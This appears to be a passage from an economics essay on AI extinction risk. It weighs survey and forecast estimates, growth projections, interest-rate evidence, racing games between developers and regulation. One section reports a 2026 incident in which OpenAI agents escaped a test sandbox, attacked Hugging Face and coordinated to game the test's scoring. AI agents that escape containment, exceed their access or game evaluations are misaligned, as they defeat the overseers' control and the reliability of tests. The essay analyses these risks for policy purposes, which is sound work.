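The most direct recent figure comes from Anthropic. Gan reports that about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic used best-effort labels to decide which work counted as safety. The figure excludes salaries and compute used to serve customers, and a single week may not be typical.

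Anthropic runs its compute as one pool, so the 6% is hard to convert into dollars. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest covered free users, internal use and research. Even if the whole $5.56 billion for the second quarter had gone to research, 6% of it would be about $330 million, or $1.3 billion a year (own calculation). Actual spending on safety compute was presumably lower.

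Other well-known figures are promises or proposals. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligent AI, over four years. Because that amount is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company buys more. A group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than alignment research. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers monitoring, internal controls and outside audits, but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

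One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. If twenty companies each spent $1.3 billion on safety compute, they would spend $26 billion together, or just under 0.1% of GDP. A full total would also include salaries and the work of universities, governments and charities. Some research makes AI both safer and more capable, such as better methods for getting models to follow instructions, and the total could change considerably depending on how much of that research is counted as safety.

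## Where do the risk and growth figures come from?

The formulas above need an extinction risk and a growth rate, and nobody has measured either for transformative AI. Risk estimates come almost entirely from asking people. Growth estimates draw on more theory and data, but they range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to 30% or more.

### What AI researchers think

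The best-known risk figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The main question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

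Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

People often leave out disempowerment when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the 10% also covers futures in which people survive without power, so we can't tell from it how much of the risk is extinction. Growiec and Prettner can use the figure as it stands only because they treat disempowerment as equivalent to death.

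Wording affects the answers in other ways too. In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098. The two questions describe similar achievements, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have stable forecasts.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The typical answer was 5%, both with no time limit and for the next hundred years, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI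 Could Destroy Humanity*. The two answers would match only if respondents thought nearly all the danger lay in the next century, or didn't think much about the period.

Nobody knows whether the 90% who didn't reply were less worried than those who did. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it sampled. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the previous round framed the extinction question. Portfolio mentions a different study, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. That doesn't contradict the 10%, since a person can take a risk seriously and worry more about something else.

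Smaller surveys show the same disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and some said they knew too little to estimate it.

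Language models' agreement with the 10% figure is weak evidence for it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many discussions of these surveys, so their answers probably reflect their training data more than the risk.

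### What forecasters think

Forecasters tend to give lower figures than AI researchers. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points coming from AI. They also list an estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Forecasting platforms reward accuracy, but this doesn't give forecasters a reason to be accurate about extinction, because losing points won't matter to them if it happens.

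The most useful recent forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

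| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Extinction is much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity, so these experts' extinction estimates should be lower, perhaps much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold. In that study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but these figures can't be used as p(doom) because a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

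### From a probability to a hazard

A probability of extinction by some date has to be converted before it can go into the welfare formula. If p is the chance of extinction over T years and the hazard is constant, then 1 − p = e^(−mT), so

m = −log(1 − p)/T.

A 10% chance over 20 years is equivalent to a hazard of 0.53% a year (−log(0.9) = 0.105, divided by 20). The same 10% spread over the 74 years to 2100 is 0.14% a year.

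*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates that several people at AI companies gave in 2026. The estimates sound comparable, but the hazards calculated from them differ (own calculation).

| Source | Chance of extinction | Period | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | about 3% from AI | to 2100 | 0.04% a year |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | ten years | more than 1.05% a year |
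| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reported) | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | three years | 40% a year |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | none given | unknown |

A small error in a forecast's period can substantially change the annual hazard it implies. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above the article has "this decade". That leaves little more than four years and more than doubles the annual hazard.

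Even a correct conversion to a yearly hazard assumes that the risk is spread evenly. A 10% risk by 2100 implies a 90% chance of surviving until then, but doesn't determine when the risk occurs. With constant utility and ρ = 3%, the expected loss is 10% of the value of the future if all the risk occurs today, 4.1% if it is spread evenly until 2100, and 1.1% if it all occurs in 2100. Mistaking the 10% for a permanent yearly hazard would give a loss of 77% (own calculation).

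The figure includes futures in which AI never takes over, so it isn't the risk at takeover either. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate branches of their decision tree, so they made up combinations that give roughly the overall figures people quote. The table shows three of these combinations, with the last column calculated from their numbers.

| Illustrative view | Chance of a takeover | p(doom) | Chance of doom if AI takes over |
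|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every branch | 25% | 19% | 75% |
| AI arrives but people probably keep control | 30% | 20% | 65% |
| AI probably takes over and is probably benign | 80% | 15% | 19% |

The overall figures are similar, but a planner deciding whether to accept a takeover needs the figures in the last column, which surveys of overall risk alone can't provide.

Forecasts also reflect what forecasters expect governments and companies to do about the danger. One commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists may be expecting a ban or strict regulation. If so, their low estimates would be a poor argument against regulation. Using those estimates to calculate the value of safety measures would also mean starting from a risk level already lowered by those measures, though nobody has paid for them yet.

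### Do the AI agent incidents change the estimates?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to game it.

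The incident is good evidence that AI agents can pursue a score by unauthorised means, that many of them can cooperate to do so, and that a company's isolation measures can fail. This evidence is relevant to the chances of misalignment and of a takeover. For example, it makes it harder to believe that an AI with a narrow goal will stay within the limits people set for it.

But the incident doesn't provide an extinction hazard. The agents were after information about a test, and people could still investigate afterwards. Getting from a break-in to extinction requires further steps, such as gaining lasting control of things people need to live, and the attack doesn't show how often any of those steps would happen. A count of incidents would also need to allow for how many agents companies were running and how closely the companies monitored them.

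How much the attack should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what she expected beforehand. If she puts the risk at 10% and thinks such an attack was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, her estimate should rise to 18% by Bayes's rule. If she thinks it was equally likely in both, her estimate should stay at 10% (own calculation). Incidents can also reduce the risk by prompting people to act. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

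The AI Impacts respondents answered more than a year before the attack, so their 10% can't reflect it. In September 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

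### Where does 30% growth come from?

At the low end of the growth estimates, Daron Acemoglu (2025) calculates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take over in that time (4.6%) by an average cost saving (14.4%).

Both numbers could easily be too low, given how much AI has improved since he chose them. But even if AI took over every task with the same cost saving, the one-time productivity gain would be 14.4%, or about 1.3% a year if spread over a decade (own calculation). Making existing tasks somewhat cheaper therefore can't produce growth of 20–30% a year. Growth that fast would require machines that replace people entirely and build more machines, or a lasting acceleration of research.

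Growiec and Prettner base their 20–30% growth figure mainly on the historical growth rate of general-purpose computing power. They don't use the growth rate of computing power used to train the most advanced AI models, which has been much higher. They expect investment to overcome some of the limits on electricity, cooling and chip miniaturisation, and think AI might also find new sources of energy.

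The historical rate supports the growth figure less than it seems to, because computing grew that fast while it was a small part of the economy and could draw on the rest for workers, buildings and power. An economy made up mostly of computers and robots would have to expand its own supply of all three just as fast.

Jones assumes 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In the kind of model he has in mind, long-run growth is proportional to the growth rate of research effort, and he calculates that 10% growth would require research effort to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. If research effort normally grows by 4% a year, it would have to grow by 20% a year, quadrupling every seven years (own calculation).

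Some evidence suggests that AI research is speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic researchers who estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though it adds that this is probably an overestimate. In tests of AI research decisions, the same model beat people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

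None of this measures the growth of the whole economy. If a single fourfold gain applied to all research, it would equal about 35 years of ordinary growth in research effort (own calculation). But to sustain 10% growth, AI would have to deliver another fourfold gain every seven years, in fields such as medicine and construction as well as software.

The main argument against explosive growth is that the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to American data. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher in 2060. That adds about half a percentage point to annual growth up to 2060 (own calculation).

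The result depends on people keeping some essential tasks. Growiec and Prettner would reply that a takeover removes this limit. This is correct within the model, but it requires that almost nothing remain for people to do. Twenty years of 30% growth, compounded continuously, multiplies output by about 400. If all of that came from removing slow human work from production, people's share of the work would have to fall to about a quarter of one percent (own calculation). Firms may eventually reach that share, but inspections, court cases and medical trials would have to run at close to machine speed.

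The evidence therefore supports faster AI research much better than it supports 30% economic growth. For a cautious planner with γ = 2, the difference matters less than it sounds, because 10% growth would give her most of the benefit of 30% growth.

### Large gains and large risks go together

A planner can't treat a risk from one survey and a growth rate from another as unrelated. An AI that can run an economy without people doesn't depend on them, and Jones argues that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the futures where it raises living standards most.

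The forecasts in the table above support him, since the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. The scenarios describe AI's abilities rather than economic growth, but explosive growth requires abilities as great as those in the rapid-progress scenario.

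Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out powerful or weak. Powerful AI takes over, raises growth to 30% and carries a 20% risk of immediate extinction. Weak AI leaves growth at 1.75% and carries no risk, so the average risk is 10%. A planner with γ = 1.5, v = 6 and ρ = 3% accepts an extinction risk of up to 16% in exchange for 30% growth. She would therefore allow the takeover if she applied the average risk to it, but she should refuse because growth reaches 30% only in futures where the risk is 20%.

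Treating growth and risk as independent also makes safety look less valuable, because it places half of the risk in futures where people have less to lose. With logarithmic utility and v = 6, removing all the risk in this example adds 53 units to expected welfare, but a planner who assumed independence would calculate only 38. With γ = 2, the figures are 23 and 22, because a rich future is then hardly better than an ordinary one (own calculation).

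The link between danger and fast growth isn't perfect. Misuse of a fairly weak AI could be dangerous without bringing fast growth, and AI that people still controlled might bring fairly fast growth with less danger.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets offer a way to estimate people's expectations without asking them. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2024) argue that expecting either explosive growth or likely extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

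In the standard model with a constant hazard and steady growth, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + m + γg.

With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 1.75% and no extinction hazard, the interest rate is 2.75%. If everyone expected 30% growth, it would be 31%. If they expected 1.75% growth and a 5% yearly hazard, it would be 7.75%. A high interest rate alone therefore can't show whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

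In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years. In their 2024 paper, they test the link between growth and interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation expectations across countries. They find that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. The effect of extinction risk is much harder to test, since no country has faced a chance of extinction that people agreed was large.

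Low rates rule out less than the formula suggests, because investors may think that transformative AI is possible but unlikely. If they see a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct before a thirty-year bond matures, the bond is worth about 10% less, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year. A 10% chance of explosive growth has about the same effect, because an extra dollar would be nearly worthless to people that rich. A 50% chance of either would add only 2.3 points (own calculation). Low rates can therefore be evidence against confident predictions that AI will transform the economy soon, but the effect of the 10% in the AI Impacts survey would be hard to detect among those of government debt, ageing populations and central bank policy.

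Investors who disagree with the market also have little reason to correct it. An investor who bets on extinction can't collect her winnings, so she gains only by borrowing and spending the money beforehand. If she bets on explosive growth instead, she gets paid when she and everyone else may already be rich. Expectations of AI could even lower interest rates if workers save more because they fear for their jobs, or if the gains go to a small group of owners.

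In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) look at how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if each release made investors think transformative AI was more likely. In a simple version of the standard model, the fall means that investors expected less growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or extraordinary wealth. This is weak evidence about what investors believe now, because the sample covers only two years of releases and other news also moves bond yields over several weeks.

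## Whose willingness to pay is it, and why is so little spent?

The models use one representative person to stand for everyone. Real people differ in wealth and in how much they would gain from AI, and most of them have no say in how developers build it. The representative person's willingness to pay may therefore be wrong for many of them. Even if it is right, the people who could act on it may have little reason to do so.

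### Rich and poor

Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk because v, the value of a year of life, rises with consumption:

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ), for γ above 1.

With γ = 2 and v = 6 for the average American, this equals 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. The next table applies this formula to a takeover that raises everyone's growth from 1.75% to 30%, at ρ = 3% (own calculation).

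| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable immediate risk, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable immediate risk, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50,000 | 16% | 62% |
| $40,000 | $240,000 | 7.8% | 59% |
| $80,000 | $1.04 million | 3.9% | 56% |
| $400,000 | $27.6 million | 0.8% | 51% |

If people with γ = 2 voted on a takeover that carried a 10% risk, everyone who consumes less than about $31,000 a year, which is most of the world's population, would vote for it.

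The formula is unreliable at both low and high levels of consumption. Jones notes that v shouldn't be less than one, because a year of life should be worth at least what a person consumes in it. With γ = 2, v falls below one when consumption is under about $11,400 a year. At the highest consumption level, the formula values one year of life at $27.6 million, which is hard to believe, so γ = 2 probably exaggerates how much rich and poor people differ.

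Wealth also distorts any total of what people would pay. With γ = 2, someone who consumes $400,000 a year would pay as much to avoid a small risk as 115 average Americans combined, so a total in dollars mostly reflects what the rich would pay. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by using the same value of life for every American.

### Average, total or worst off

Growiec and Prettner's general welfare function has a parameter for how much the planner dislikes inequality, in addition to the weight on population size. Total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the wellbeing of the worst-off person are special cases of this function. Total and average wellbeing lead to the same choices if the population stays constant.

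In Growiec and Prettner's version of average wellbeing, the planner cares only about total consumption, so a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. A planner who averages people's utilities instead gives more weight to a dollar that goes to someone poor. Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their calculations and say they may therefore underestimate the harm from a misaligned AI.

Two examples show how much this matters, again with γ = 2, v = 6 at average consumption and ρ = 3%. In the first, everyone starts with the same consumption, but only a tenth of people get 30% growth and the rest stay at 1.75%. In the second, half the people consume half the average, the other half consume one and a half times the average, and everyone gets 30% growth. The table gives the highest immediate risk the planner accepts (own calculation).

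| What the planner looks at | Only a tenth of people gain | Everyone gains from an unequal start |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Average of people's utilities | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 0% | 16% |

When only a tenth of people gain, average consumption still ends up growing at almost 30% a year, because that tenth soon accounts for nearly all consumption. The other nine tenths would face the same risk of extinction without gaining anything. A planner who considers only average consumption accepts more than seven times as much risk as one who considers each person's utility.

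Concern for the worst-off can favour taking more risk. If poor people share fully in the growth, a planner who cares only about them accepts the largest risk in the table. An estimate of acceptable risk therefore needs an assumption about who gets the gains, and the published thresholds in effect assume that everyone shares in them.

### People who aren't born yet

Future people can't pay for safety research, and *The Paradox of Doom* contains a simple model of how much this matters. In the model, humanity goes extinct each year with probability m. If it survives, each person dies with probability d, and births add a fraction b to the population.

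A selfish person multiplies next year's utility by (1 − m)(1 − d), the chance that she is still alive. She doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants multiplies it by (1 − m)(1 − d)(1 + b). If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only 1 − m is left, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

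Growiec and Prettner also consider the evolutionary "selfish gene" view, which counts copies of a person's genes. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births replace only part of what deaths remove. With a constant population, the factor is (1 − m)(1 − d)^(1−α), where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well births make up for deaths.

The table assumes a death rate of 1% a year, an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, α = ½ and constant utility u. Like the model, it leaves out every other reason for discounting (own calculation).

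| Whose wellbeing counts | Discount rate | Value of the future | Increase if the extinction hazard halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own | 1.1% | 91u | 5% |
| Her genetic line | 0.6% | 167u | 9% |
| All generations | 0.1% | 1,000u | 100% |

Halving the hazard is worth about 4u to the selfish person and 1,000u to someone who counts all generations, so most of the value of preventing extinction goes to future people, who can't vote or pay. Jones's estimate of optimal spending nearly doubled when he also counted just one future generation.

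### Is extinction worse than everyone dying separately?

Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from the choices of people who expect others to outlive them. A roofer who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay knows that her children and friends will probably be fine if she falls. Extinction would kill them too, so the price she puts on her own risk may be too low for a risk to everyone.

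Extinction might also destroy things that no individual death does. *The Paradox of Doom* mentions human history and heritage, and a possibly glorious future. It also suggests that the past may be valuable only for what it offers people alive today, and that the expected value of the future may already be part of present utility. The second point holds only if the welfare formula counts future people, and the value of a statistical life doesn't count them.

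An example illustrates Growiec and Prettner's evolutionary argument for extra caution about shared risks. Suppose a tenth of a population dies in each generation and births keep its size constant. Now suppose the birth rate is the same, but instead of separate deaths there is a 10% chance each generation that everyone dies. After 20 generations, the expected size of the population is the same as before, but there is an 88% chance that nobody is left and a 12% chance that the population is about eight times as large (own calculation). A planner who adds up expected lives is indifferent between the two cases, but most people would probably prefer the separate deaths.

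But extra caution about extinction can lead to more deaths. A planner who considers extinction three times as bad as the same number of separate deaths would rather let a quarter of humanity die for certain than accept a 10% chance of extinction. Everyone alive would then face a 25% risk of death instead of 10%. People who care only about their own survival would reasonably object. People who care about their families and about later generations might accept some extra personal risk to make sure somebody survives, though perhaps not that much.

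### Everyone benefits, but who pays?

Companies probably spend less than 0.1% of American GDP on computing for AI safety, compared with the 1% or more that Jones thinks is justified. Spending so little isn't necessarily a mistake, since optimal spending is zero in the corrected version of his baseline, which has a 1% risk. It needs explaining if the risk is nearer 10%, or if research is much cheaper than he assumes.

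One explanation is that safety is a public good. Research that prevents extinction protects even people who didn't pay for it, so each payer is tempted to leave the cost to others. In the corrected model with a 10% risk, the first dollar spent on safety brings $4.23 of benefit. If the population were split into five equal groups that each counted only their own benefit, a group would get back 85 cents from the first dollar it spent. No group would spend anything, although all five would be better off if they paid together (own calculation).

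This explains the behaviour of individuals and companies better than that of large governments. If $10 billion of research lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, Americans would gain $330 billion in total but only $1,000 each, so nobody would pay for it alone. The total gain exceeds the cost, so the United States should fund the research even if it ignored the benefits to other countries.

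Governments may spend little because they don't believe in the risk. Growiec and Prettner think researchers and policymakers usually dismiss dangers that have never materialised. Doing so is especially unwise with extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the first case.

### Why racing developers ignore the size of the disaster

AI developers know more about the risk than most people, and they would die in a catastrophe too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why this may not slow them down.

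Two players, for example the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I. The AI is aligned with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and the player who deployed second gets a share S of that. If it is misaligned, each player loses D. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], regardless of the size of the disaster, D.

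For instance, suppose I is 1, π is 80%, V is 10 and D is 100, and the leader gets the whole prize. The leader's expected loss is 13 and the follower's is 20. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the expected losses are 33 and 40. Leading is better by 7 in both cases, so a player who believes her rival is about to deploy will deploy first.

The table shows how valuable the AI has to be for each reason to deploy (own calculation from Tan's formulas).

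| Reason to deploy | Value needed if D = 100 | Value needed if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The leader expects a gain | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| The two players together expect a gain | 51.25 | 101.25 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this range. Even a developer who deploys only when she expects a gain will deploy too early, because she ignores her rival's loss. The value in the last row is still too low for humanity as a whole, because it leaves out everyone except the two players.

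Racing also leaves less time for safety research. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how fast people learn. If λ is 0.2, the chance is 80% after eight years of research and 33% after two (own calculation). A developer who takes the extra six years gives up the prize, while everyone shares the benefit.

Developers who believe they are safer than their rivals have another reason to hurry. If a player thinks her own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and her rival's has a 70% chance, deploying first reduces her expected loss by a tenth of D. With D = 100, she would deploy first even if the AI had no economic value. In this case, a bigger catastrophe makes her race harder. Even if she is right that her AI is safer, her rival may believe the opposite and hurry for the same reason.

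The argument's weak point is its assumption that each player expects the other to deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is much better than losing 13 or 20, so mutual restraint can be stable as long as each trusts the other. In a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, restraint can be stable when the loss from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his the race is already under way. Which model fits better depends on whether players can verify that their rivals have stopped. Tan says that reliable monitoring would remove the pressure while the rival is still far from deployment, but could trigger a final sprint when the rival gets close.

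Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, the follower's share would have to be about 49% for the leader to delay deployment until both players together expect a gain. The other is to make the leader deposit money that she loses if she deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, to have the same effect. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much, but says a smaller deposit would also delay deployment. In his formula, however, the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, while in his proposal she loses it for deploying without a certificate. The 2D rule therefore works only if certificates reliably indicate the actual risk.

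### Can a greater danger make people pay less?

Growiec and Prettner offer a different explanation in *The Paradox of Doom*. The extinction hazard raises the discount rate in all versions of their model, so they conclude that people who see more danger will invest less in preventing it, which makes extinction even more likely.

The same economists also find that people would give up most of their consumption to make AI safe. The two results seem to conflict because they are about different kinds of reduction in the hazard. The next table shows what three kinds are worth, with constant utility u and ρ = 3% (own calculation).

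| Extinction hazard per year | Cut by 0.1 percentage points | Cut by half | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1u | 0.5u | 1.1u |
| 1% | 0.6u | 3.6u | 8.3u |
| 5% | 0.2u | 5.7u | 20.8u |
| 20% | 0.02u | 3.3u | 29.0u |

The paradox holds when the hazard is cut by a fixed amount. If humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, cutting the hazard by a tenth of a percentage point hardly helps. Removing the whole hazard is worth more the larger the hazard is, and the high payments are for removing all of it. Halving the hazard also becomes more valuable as the hazard rises, up to about 4.2% a year. In Jones's model, research removes a share of the risk, so the paradox wouldn't reduce spending at most of the hazards people consider plausible.

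Growiec and Prettner partly allow for this. They make an exception for when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, and suggest that convincing them of this may be the only way out of the paradox. Their model has no spending decision, so they infer the effect on prevention from the discount rate alone.

The paradox also doesn't explain well why people who deny the risk spend so little. Someone who thinks the hazard is zero will pay nothing to remove it, so admitting that AI is dangerous can only increase what she would pay to make it completely safe. But admitting this could reduce what she would pay for protection against other dangers, such as pandemics.

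Ordinary impatience probably matters more. *The Paradox of Doom* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, although the estimates vary enormously. Economists typically use about 5% in models of the whole economy. A benefit ten years away keeps 61% of its value at 5%, but only 4% at 33% (own calculation). If voters are anywhere near as impatient as the people in the experiments, they will support much less safety spending than a planner would, even if they agree with her about the risk.

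Tan's result doesn't depend on patience at all. Patient developers would still race if each expected the other to deploy.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

In the threshold models, the choice is whether to accept or refuse a takeover. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a society that can adopt a new technology in one sector at a time and learn about its dangers as it goes. They point out that Jones's model and Aschenbrenner's early one leave out both the speed of adoption and this kind of learning.

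In the model, nobody knows at first whether the technology will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year. When it strikes, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage, and each has a probability η of being unable to go back to the old technology. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that none is coming.

Let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and δ the damage as a multiple of Q_N. If q is the current chance that a disaster is coming, and the damage is greater than the output, the sector should switch when

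Q_N − Q_O > qλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector can't go back, multiplied by everything it would then lose. Sectors that could do more damage should therefore switch later.

In the example below, the new technology starts out 50% more productive, and the old one grows by 2% a year. The discount rate is 5%, λ is 10% a year, and η is 50%. The last two columns show the largest damage, as a multiple of output, at which a sector should switch (own calculation from Acemoglu and Lensman's formula).

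| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Limit if the new technology grows by 3% | Limit if it grows by 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no adoption | no adoption |
| 10 | 27% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 5% | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Faster growth eventually makes slower adoption better, the opposite of its effect on Growiec and Prettner's thresholds. The potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so society loses relatively little by waiting a few years.

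Applying these results directly to extinction would be risky. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, which leave people alive to abandon the technology where they can. They assume that extra output can make up for damage at a fixed rate, and note Jones's point that this may not be true of existential risk. Society in their model also learns at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. A safe decade with weaker AI may be little evidence that an AI able to take over would be safe, because the danger might appear only once AI has that ability.

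Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is more useful for the period before a takeover, when people can still reverse most of their decisions. They find that companies that pay for only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this completely. Governments that can't set such taxes can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.
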